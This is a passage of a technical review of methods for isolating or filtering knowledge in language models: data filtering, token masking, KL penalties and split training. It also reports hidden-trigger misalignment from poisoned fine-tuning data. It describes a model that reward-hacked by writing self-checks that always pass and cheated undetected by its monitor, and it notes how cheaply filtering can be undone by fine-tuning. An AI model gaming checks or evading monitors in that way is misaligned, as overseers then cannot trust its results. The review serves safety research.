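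The compartments also leaked in some domains. Without the instruction, models trained on risky financial advice still gave misaligned answers 6.25 to 16.25 per cent of the time. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge. All the experiments used LoRA adapters, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

This kind of compartment is no safeguard, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger will usually leave it out of the tests. Dubiński and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when they changed "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7 per cent of the answers were misaligned.

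Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat also made a model look safer than it was. When 20 per cent of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly aligned on the standard questions, but its rate of misaligned answers rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples did not remove the problem from a model first trained on insecure code. Even the educational dataset from the original study caused misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

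A user can therefore activate the compartment by accident. Someone using a coding assistant, for example, routinely enters code-like prompts. The developer can't simply delete the compartment because nobody knows which parameters hold it.

### Limiting the spread within one model

Mai and Kaczér argue that a model learns to associate the whole context with bad answers because it never sees a good answer in that context. They first tried adding ordinary safety examples, equal to 20 per cent of the harmful dataset. Misalignment on the standard questions fell to between 1.9 and 5.6 per cent, but one sentence about the user's situation in the harmful domain raised it to 18.9 per cent for security, 41.9 per cent for law and 58.2 per cent for medicine.

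Mai and Kaczér then took from the harmful dataset sentences that described a user's situation and added them to copies of the safety examples, leaving the good answers unchanged. With the same total number of examples, the three rates fell to 2.6, 6.1 and 12.8 per cent. Copies without the extra sentences didn't help. The method worked without anyone labelling the harmful examples or naming their domain, but they tested it on only one model, and it can't cover a trigger that is missing from the training prompts.

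A different approach is to penalise a model for changing its answers outside the domain it is meant to learn. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln[p(y) / q(y)]

Here p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models give to answer y. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18. It would be zero if the probabilities had stayed the same. Training then minimises

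L = L_task + βD

where D is now the average divergence over a set of prompts on which the model should keep its old behaviour, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In 2025, researchers compared seven methods for learning a narrow task without unwanted changes elsewhere. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to learn to give bad medical advice but stay aligned on other subjects. The researchers had only about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these into the training data didn't prevent misalignment unless they were weighted so heavily that the model got worse at the task. The KL penalty gave a better trade-off than the more complicated methods, which included holding the model's internal activations near their original values. One likely reason is that mixing teaches the model to copy particular answers, while the penalty preserves its whole range of likely answers.

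Their other test used harmless data to train Gemma-2b, a small Google model, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples, the user proposed a correct answer and asked for confirmation. The model got better at mathematics but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, even about capital cities and medicine. Results varied widely between runs, but they suggest that a model can learn a bad habit from a domain that contains no bad examples.

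Every method in the comparison involved some trade-off between the task and alignment. The medical test also used standard questions without cues from the training data, so it can't show whether the KL penalty removes misalignment or only hides it.

### What separate models would prevent

If the clues to a dangerous fact are divided between two restricted domains, training a separate model on each prevents either from making the inference. This may not be the most common case, because the experiments with invented facts suggest that models more easily combine new information with general knowledge, which every model needs. All the clues about City 50337 came from one dataset, so a separate model trained on that dataset would still identify the city as Paris. Isolation would keep the answer out of the other models as long as their training data didn't contain enough clues.

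Emergent misalignment can arise from a single harmful dataset, so it would still occur in a model trained on that dataset alone. It might even be more obvious there, without ordinary examples to suppress it. Isolation would protect the other models, which is valuable if the harmful domain has a narrow use, but it doesn't help a developer who needs the model trained on the harmful data to behave well.

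Separation might reduce misalignment if several domains each contain some bad data. In the persona experiments, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains increased broad misalignment. Splitting the domains would give each model less bad data, all from one domain, but whether this reduces misalignment needs a direct test.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental evidence for isolation. It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend, so the results may not carry over to emergent misalignment. Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and supply code that checked its own answer. It could cheat by writing a check that always passed, or in subtler ways that the monitor couldn't detect. Penalising the attempts the monitor flagged stopped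 the obvious cheating, but the model learned to cheat undetected about 26 per cent of the time.

Ward and colleagues instead added two groups of neurons to the model and let the flagged attempts update only one of them. They also switched that group off while training the model on programming problems that offered no way to cheat. When they deleted the group after training, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In a control run, every attempt updated both groups, and deleting the same group left a cheating rate of about 22 per cent, so confining the flagged attempts made a large difference. Before the deletion, however, up to 38 per cent of the model's attempts included checks it had written that always passed.

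## Filtering a domain out of a single model

The hard part of filtering is finding the text to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered about 410 million web documents. That was far too many for people to read, so the team had to rely on software, which misses some dangerous documents and removes many harmless ones.

### How a filter works

The developer first decides what the model shouldn't know and collects examples. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that knew little about the biology behind biological weapons. They used 24,453 papers from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public collection of papers and test questions, as examples of what to remove, and another 66,360 papers on general biology as examples of what to keep. WMDP's biology questions cover material that is related to weapons but fairly harmless, so researchers can study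 removal without handling dangerous information.

Every document then went through a screen that took little compute. A language model picked out technical terms from the target papers, and the researchers kept 6,178 terms that had at least 40 per cent of their uses in those papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of the total, went straight into the training data.

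The other 8 per cent can go to a classifier, a small model that estimates the probability that a document belongs to the target domain. The classifier is slower than the screen, which only matches words, but it can take context into account. The example papers were almost all scientific, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite them as lectures, articles and exams. Otherwise the classifier might have recognised dangerous information only when it looked like a journal paper.

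The developer also has to set a threshold, the probability above which the filter removes a document. O'Brien and colleagues chose 0.0105, so the filter removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1 per cent chance of belonging to the domain. In the data for the final stage of pretraining, this removed about 5 per cent of the documents, while a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2 per cent.

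Finally, the developer trains a new model from random parameters, because an existing model may already have learned the domain. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same number of tokens, so that any difference between the models would come from the content of the data. Even the most compute-intensive version of their filter added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in a training run.

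### Precision and recall

Recall is the share of the target documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of the removed documents that really belong to the target domain:

recall = target documents removed / all target documents

precision = target documents removed / all documents removed

Suppose a collection has a million documents, of which 1,000 are about dangerous virology. A cautious filter removes 980 of them, a recall of 98 per cent, but it also removes 5 per cent of the other 999,000, which is 49,950 documents. Its precision is only about 1.9 per cent, because just 980 of the 50,930 documents it removes are about dangerous virology. Precision is this low because the domain is rare. If half the collection were about dangerous virology, a filter with the same error rates would have a precision of about 95 per cent.

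A classifier can recover much of the harmless text that the screen wrongly flagged. Suppose it clears 90 per cent of those documents but also 5 per cent of the virology documents that the screen caught. The number of harmless documents lost falls to 4,995 and precision rises to about 16 per cent, but 69 virology documents now reach the model instead of 20.

On test documents, the word screen used by O'Brien and colleagues had a recall of 98 per cent. Its precision was 58 per cent on scientific papers and 44 per cent after they added web pages. More than a third of the documents in that larger test belonged to the target domain, surely a much higher share than on the web. They didn't measure precision on the training data itself because labelling enough of it would have been too difficult. But if one web document in 1,000 belonged to the domain, a screen that flagged 8.42 per cent of all documents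 would have a precision of at most 1.2 per cent.

Even after the classifier stage, random samples of the removed documents included an article about a college basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, a report on oil prices and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. Losing such documents probably does little harm, since plenty of similar text remains. Ordinary biology text is more at risk because it most resembles the target text and there is less of it.

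### What Deep Ignorance found

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent of the original questions right, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they never showed the model the options together and took as its answer the option to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on either version.

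| Filter | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word screen only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word screen, plus classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word screen and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models scored about as well as guessing when the answer options weren't shown together, and better than guessing when they were, perhaps because the models could still rule out some implausible answers. General performance hardly fell. Two of the filtered models have higher averages than the unfiltered one, but most of the increase comes from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, so it is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

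The researchers then tested whether the filtered models could relearn the removed material by fine-tuning them on about 305 million tokens of the target papers over 10,000 steps. They report that filtering withstood over ten times as much of this training as earlier safeguards that developers add to finished models. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged.

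The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so computing costs wouldn't deter many people. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that good training data may be the main obstacle. WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 turning its papers and questions into a usable resource, and a collection of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much such a collection would help an attacker.

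Filtering offered little protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers used Claude to write 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well, while models with circuit breaking did not. Combining filtering and circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. A search tool could also supply the missing information, although a person with the same tool could find the documents directly.

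Two attempts to improve on filtering had different results. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to the training data to teach the model wrong facts. This had no clear benefit and often raised the model's biothreat scores. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that deliberately made the model worse at medicine. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text, measured in tokens, to match an unfiltered model's loss than after filtering alone. This is a large gain, but it was measured on a small model, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

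### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering on its own models, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as the target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six kinds of classifier. They had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and dangerous WMDP questions. They ranked the classifiers by F1 score, which is high only if precision P and recall R are both high:

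F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A high F1 score does not guarantee that a filter will work in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96 on generated test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole training collection, so the researchers used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94. When they added Claude as a second step, the model trained on the filtered data answered the dangerous questions slightly better than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones.

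With the small classifier alone, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because they measure from the 25 per cent that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

The filtered model lost 33 per cent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The three filters in the table above lost between 42 and 50 per cent by the same calculation with the options shown, although the models and questions were different. In Anthropic's experiment, even the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so it had little dangerous knowledge to lose. A more capable model might lose a larger or smaller share.

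Performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and harmless chemistry and biology did not fall significantly at the chosen threshold. The mathematics results were noisy, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others. Overly aggressive filtering damaged chemistry and biology performance most. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning or information in the prompt would restore the lost capability.

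### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A long article about farming may contain two sentences on treating an infection. A document filter has to keep or remove the whole article. Those two sentences can matter, because models learn from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from fragments of French text in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, label each token separately. Their models were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. To get labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into features that people can often describe in words. They found 600 medical features, marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the labels to neighbouring tokens. They then trained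 a small classifier to predict these labels with little compute.

They tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but not learn to predict them. The loss becomes

L = −Σ mₜ ln pₜ

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t, and mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Removal does the same but also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them. This leaves gaps in the surrounding text, while loss masking leaves the text intact but may let the model learn something about medical words from their context.

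At a given level of medical loss, token filtering harmed performance in biology less than document filtering did. Its advantage in removing medical knowledge grew with model size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model could have matched the medical loss of the token-removal model with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, and that of the document-filtered model with about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects.

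Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, despite the worry that larger models need more thorough filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse if much larger models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filtering misses.

The relearning test showed a smaller effect than the factor of 7,000. The researchers measured how much medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to return to the level of the unfiltered model, and compared filtering with RMU, a leading method of unlearning after training. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and removal 13 times. Document filtering was therefore only slightly harder to undo than RMU, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger gap between filtering and post-training safeguards. The two studies used different domains, safeguards and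 attacks, and it is hard to tell which difference mattered most.

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text. This reduces performance somewhat on all subjects, but a large enough model can still learn the wanted ones from the text that remains.

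### Refusing questions about a missing domain

A model without medical knowledge may still try to answer medical questions. For example, one filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would usually prefer the model to refuse, but teaching a model to refuse questions about a subject it was never trained on might be harder.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering learned the task badly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

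The likely explanation is that a model trained with token removal only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it should have trouble telling unfamiliar subjects apart. Rathi and Radford found this when they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. Filtered models separated medicine from other subjects about as well as the unfiltered model did, but they struggled to tell these two medical fields apart.

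Filtering several domains out of a model doesn't give fine-grained control over how it handles each one. A developer who has removed both neurology and infectious disease can teach the model to refuse questions about either. It would be much harder to teach it to refuse questions about one and refer users to a doctor for the other.

### The case for keeping bad data

Some researchers argue that a model needs to see bad material in order to avoid producing it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this for toxic language. Their argument starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its internal activations. A model has more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

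Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, for j ≠ i

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and some harmless concept have an overlap of 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless direction. In a tiny transformer trained on artificial sequences, the entanglement of a rare feature fell as the researchers gave the model more examples of it. More toxic text might therefore make toxicity easier to remove without side effects.

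To test this on language, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an online forum with a lot of abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from zero to 25 per cent. They used steering to shift each model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. Toxicity after steering was lowest with about 10 per cent 4chan data. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary web text as a measure of damage.

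| Training data and steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic before steering, but steering reduced its toxicity much more. When both models were weakly steered, the 4chan model was less toxic than the clean model on both sets of prompts, at nearly the same loss. Its advantage was less consistent with stronger steering. At a loss of about 2.85 to 2.88, it was far less toxic than the clean model on Toxigen but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts.

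The benefit also appeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. After this training, the model with 10 per cent 4chan data scored 27.5 on Toxigen, compared with 38.9 for the model with clean data. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the difference was less than two points. Of 200 adversarial prompts, 38.5 per cent succeeded against the strongly steered 4chan model and 46 per cent against the strongly steered clean model, a difference of only 15 prompts.

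The refusal results seem to conflict with this, since removing medical tokens made refusal easier. Rathi and Radford argue that the tasks are different. A filtered model has rarely seen medical vocabulary, so medical questions stand out. Toxic text is mostly ordinary words, so the model has to learn which uses of them are toxic. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar distinction between knowledge and propensities. Making a pathogen requires precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, while a model can be rude or agree to a harmful request without any such facts. They tested models whose training data another team had filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found them only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning and much easier to mislead with examples in the prompt.

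This distinction fits the evidence well but doesn't fully answer the objection. The model trained with document filtering learned refusal badly even though the domain was medicine, and most filters work on documents. A developer who uses document filtering to remove dangerous knowledge should check that the model still refuses the right questions. For toxicity, the developer has good reason to keep some toxic data and train the toxic behaviour out.

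*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) extends the idea of keeping bad data in training to dangerous knowledge. The method trains a model to give hazardous answers only after a special marker and to refuse otherwise. The company running the model adds the marker through its software, and a user who pastes it into a prompt gets a refusal. One model can then serve both the public and a virology laboratory, but it still contains the knowledge, and the paper acknowledges the risk that someone will get around the marker. Anyone running an open-weight model could add the marker themselves.

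### One run, one capability profile

Even a perfect filter produces a model with the same capabilities for every user. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, which makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers as well as to attackers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that methods such as GRAM avoid this by confining a domain to removable parameters, which produces versions with and without the capability.

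A developer can partly get around the limit without retraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users of a closed model access to a database of the missing material, since filtered models can use information in the prompt. This should work for looking up facts but may be a poor substitute for training when a task needs a broad understanding of the subject.

Rathi and Radford propose releasing the filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the second model by training the filtered one on the missing material. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

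## Training separate models from a shared start

The simplest way to isolate a domain is to train a separate model on it, but the developer then has to repeat the training for everything the models have in common, such as grammar, arithmetic and general knowledge. Branching avoids some of this repetition by training one model first and then specialising copies of it.

Every copy inherits whatever the original model had learned, so a domain that appears in the shared stage isn't isolated from any of them.

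### Sharding for deletion

An early form of this idea addressed privacy laws that let people ask a company to erase their data. A model trained on the data may have memorised some of it, and retraining the model without it works but takes a lot of compute. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that takes less, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer divides the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

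The developer also cuts each shard into slices, adds them one at a time during training, and saves the model before each addition. Retraining can then start from the last version trained without the deleted item. With S shards of R slices each, deleting one item is at best S(R + 1)/2 times as fast as full retraining, or 510 times as fast for 20 shards of 50 slices. The measured savings were much smaller because multiple deletions are usually spread across several shards. Processing eight deletions from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining.

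Splitting the data reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on simple tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the drop was 19.45 points because each model was trained on only a few examples of each category. Starting all the models from the same pretrained network reduced the drop to about 2 points, but the developer then can't use SISA to delete the data used to pretrain that network.

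Small classifiers can stay accurate when their training data is split into many shards. *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026) raised the number of shards from 5 to 200 on a task of rating film reviews, and accuracy fell only from 80.7 to 78.6 per cent. For large language models, *DP2Unlearning* (2025) calls SISA impractical because saving, retraining and running so many models takes too much computing and memory. Any later exchange between the models weakens their isolation. *IDSISA* (2026) lets the models teach each other to preserve accuracy, so when data is deleted, it must retrain every model that the data could have influenced through this teaching.

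### Branch-Train-Merge

Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, divided text by source, such as court opinions or Reddit posts, whereas SISA normally assigns data to shards at random. They trained a seed model on a mixture of sources and copied it, then trained each copy on one source to make it an expert. The merge step adds each expert to a collection, where it keeps its own parameters. The system weights each expert's prediction by how likely the text so far is to come from that expert's domain. If it estimates an 80 per cent chance that a text is legal and a 20 per cent chance that it is journalistic, and the two experts give the next word probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the combined probability is 0.42.

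Eight experts with 1.3 billion parameters each reached an average perplexity of 14.6 across 16 domains. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. A single model of the same size, trained with the same compute, scored 16.3. When Li and colleagues assigned text to the experts at random, perplexity was 18.9, worse than the single model, so the benefit depended on giving each expert a real domain. In a larger test, 64 smaller experts roughly matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model that had used about 2.5 times as much compute.

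A developer can remove a domain by deleting its expert, but this guarantees complete forgetting only if the seed never saw that domain. Deleting the relevant expert raised average perplexity from 17.2 to 26.6 when the seed had trained on all eight domains, and from 19.2 to 32.8 when the seed had trained only on JavaScript code.

### Why not train each specialist from scratch?

Starting each specialist from random parameters would give the strictest isolation, but some skills may be very hard to learn from narrow data. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) showed this with an artificial task. A network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches. Each switch selects a different group of four positions in the string, and the network has to determine whether the selected positions contain an odd or even number of ones. It has to learn which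 positions each switch selects. It must check four positions when one switch is on and 16 when all four are on.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on equal amounts of the four simple tasks and the combined task. Twenty-seven of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, typically in the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the combined task alone, with five times as many examples of it, and none learned it.

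The simple tasks act as a curriculum. Once a network can compute whether each group is odd or even, it only has to combine four answers. If the groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 4 ones, the answers are odd, even, odd and even, which combine to even. A network trained only on the combined task has to find all 16 positions at once, and finding 15 of them doesn't help because the last one can always change the answer.

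Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) offers weak evidence of the same effect. A small model trained only on the harder puzzles from a reasoning benchmark did worse than one trained on a larger set of mostly easier puzzles, though the smaller amount of data may explain the difference.

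Some developers train specialist models from scratch, but not necessarily on narrow data. Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter finance model, and according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), general text made up nearly half of its roughly 700 billion training tokens.

### Cutting a specialist out of a general model

If broad training is necessary, a developer might train one general model and delete the parts that a specialist doesn't need. This would work well if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of odd-or-even tasks, then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. The networks often kept some ability on the other family, and a little more training restored some of the lost performance. The two families were much more entangled in some networks than in others.

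They had more success when they first trained the network further on the wanted task with a penalty on its parameters:

L + λ Σ ‖θ_g‖

Here θ_g is the vector of parameters belonging to neuron g, ‖θ_g‖ is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes whole neurons towards zero unless the wanted task needs them. Afterwards, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted task no matter how many neurons they kept.

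The results for a real language model were less encouraging. Michaud and colleagues cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, to specialise it in Python code. After some further training, removing random parts worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Their method didn't find a distinct set of Python neurons, if one exists. Cutting down the general model still took less data than training a small one from scratch, so it may be a good way to make a small specialist model. But isolation depends on the smaller model losing its other skills, and they didn't test for that.

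### Apple's split model training

A branched model keeps the benefits of broad training, but the developer has to decide when to branch. Li and colleagues got the best results when the seed took 40 to 60 per cent of the compute, with little difference between 20 and 80 per cent. At Apple, Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, worked out a way to calculate the split. Their method has four steps:

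1. Sort a large collection of web text into K clusters of similar passages. They used a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, and an algorithm to group passages whose numbers were close. Most of their experiments used 16 clusters of roughly equal size.
2. Train a seed model on D tokens from all the clusters.
3. Make K copies of the seed and train each on D′ tokens from its own cluster.
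4. Send each new text to one copy. A router compares the start of the text with the centre of each cluster and picks the nearest.

The total training budget is D + K × D′ tokens. With a budget of 240 billion tokens, a seed model trained on 80 billion of them (D) and 16 clusters (K), each copy trains on another (240 − 80)/16 = 10 billion tokens (D′).

Each copy trains on about 15 billion tokens from its own cluster, 5 billion during the seed stage and 10 billion afterwards. A single model trained on all 240 billion tokens would also train on about 15 billion from that cluster. The copy skips 150 billion tokens from the other clusters, so it avoids their interference but loses the transfer from them. It also trains on most of its own cluster's data last, which may help by itself.

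### When to split

Suppose the seed has trained on D tokens and the developer can afford δ more, where δ is small. Spending them on general training changes the average loss by δ × ∂L/∂D, where ∂L/∂D is the change in loss per general token. If the developer splits the model instead, each copy gets only δ/K tokens, and the average loss changes by (δ/K) × ∂L/∂D′. The two options are equally good when

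K × ∂L/∂D = ∂L/∂D′

with D′ at zero. Both derivatives are negative because training lowers the loss. If a billion general tokens would lower the average loss by 0.001, splitting into 16 copies pays only if a billion tokens from its own cluster would lower a copy's loss by more than 0.016.

This condition gives the smallest budget at which splitting is worthwhile. Seto and colleagues found that this minimum is higher for larger models. The condition doesn't give the best time to split when the budget is larger, because a better seed benefits every copy. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a budget of 720 billion tokens, they trained the seed on 340 billion, which left about 24 billion for each copy.

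To calculate the best split, they needed a formula that predicts the loss. They used

L(N, D, D′) = E₀ + E_Δ + A / (D′^α₁ + cD^α₂) + B / N^κ

where N is the number of parameters in the model. E₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and however long the training. The term with A shrinks as the model trains on more tokens of either kind, and c and the exponents set how much general tokens count compared with specialised ones. The term with B shrinks as the model gets larger. E_Δ is the penalty for making one model cover every domain:

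E_Δ = E_p / {[1 + (N/N_s)^γ₁] × [1 + (D′/D_s)^γ₂]}

It shrinks as the model grows or specialises. The remaining symbols are constants that the researchers fitted to their training runs.

Seto and colleagues chose a formula in which general training alone can't reduce E_Δ, reasoning that a model of limited size can't learn everything in every domain. This assumption is plausible for small models, but it makes the formula favour splitting at very large budgets regardless of the results at smaller ones.

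The formula works well within the tested range. When fitted to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted the loss of 2.7-billion-parameter models with an average error of 0.012. Nobody has shown that it holds at the scale of frontier models.

### Phone books and web text

Seto and colleagues first tested splitting on made-up phone books, with a model of only 12.9 million parameters. They used two books, each with 80,000 random names and numbers, and varied how many entries the books shared.

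When the books were identical, a longer shared stage was always better. When they had half their entries in common or none, the copies remembered most if the shared stage took 20 to 40 per cent of the training. Beyond that, accuracy fell towards zero as the shared stage grew, because one small model couldn't memorise both books. Surprisingly, some shared training helped even when the books were completely different, probably because the seed learned how to look up a name, which was useful for both. With twice as much training, the copies could also memorise everything without a shared stage.

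Models with 1.3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern when trained on pairs of web-text clusters. A longer shared stage helped for the two most similar clusters and mostly hurt for less similar pairs. With all 16 clusters, however, splitting at the start did much worse than training a single model. Only a much smaller model, with 125 million parameters and a very large amount of training for its size, did better with no shared stage. This fits the evidence that domains compete for capacity when a model is small.

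The researchers then compared split and single models, trained with about the same compute, on eight question-answering tests. The averages below come from their scores on the individual tests.

| System | Average score | Parameters stored | Parameters used for one text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1.3B model | 62.3% | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Sixteen 1.3B copies | 64.3% | 20.8 billion | 1.3 billion |
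| One 2.7B model | 64.2% | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Sixteen 2.7B copies | 65.6% | 43.2 billion | 2.7 billion |
| One 6.7B model | 65.1% | 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion |

Splitting the 2.7-billion-parameter model raised its score on a set of hard school science questions from 40.7 to 45.8 per cent, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, rose only from 37.4 to 38.5 per cent. Its score fell slightly on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

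Seto and colleagues also claim that, at large budgets, a single model needs up to 50 times as much data to match the loss of the split models. This is almost certainly a prediction from their formula. Their longest run used 720 billion tokens, so they could have observed a factor of 50 only against split models trained on less than 15 billion. The formula also makes very large factors inevitable, because a single model can never get rid of E_Δ. Past some point, no amount of data lets it catch up, even if the difference in loss is tiny. The gain of 1.5 to 2 points on the tests is a better guide to what a developer would get.

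### Sixteen times the parameters

The sixteen 2.7-billion-parameter copies beat the 6.7-billion-parameter model by about half a point, but together they have more than six times as many parameters. They take less computation to run on any one text, but the developer has to keep them all in memory or load them as needed. In one test with 1.3-billion-parameter copies, keeping only the seven most relevant to the questions lowered the average from 61.5 to 61.0 per cent, and keeping two lowered it to 59.6.

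A fairer comparison would be with one model that has as many parameters as the separate models combined. A mixture-of-experts model is a natural candidate because it also stores many more parameters than it uses for each token. Seto and colleagues split a 3.8-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model into 16 copies, which lowered perplexity by 2.2 per cent on average. About two-fifths of the improvement came from one cluster. But they compared the copies with a single 3.8-billion-parameter model, so the split system again had 16 times as many parameters.

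In *KALAVAI*, Kumaresan (2026) made a closer comparison on a small scale. Three specialists with 410 million parameters each, joined by a router, had a loss 7.7 per cent lower than that of the best specialist alone, while a single centrally trained model with 1.4 billion parameters had a loss 10.9 per cent lower. Kumaresan concludes that the advantage of separate training is data privacy for contributors, and doesn't claim that it produces a better model. The experiment doesn't establish how Apple's method, which runs only one copy for each text, would compare with a single centrally trained model.

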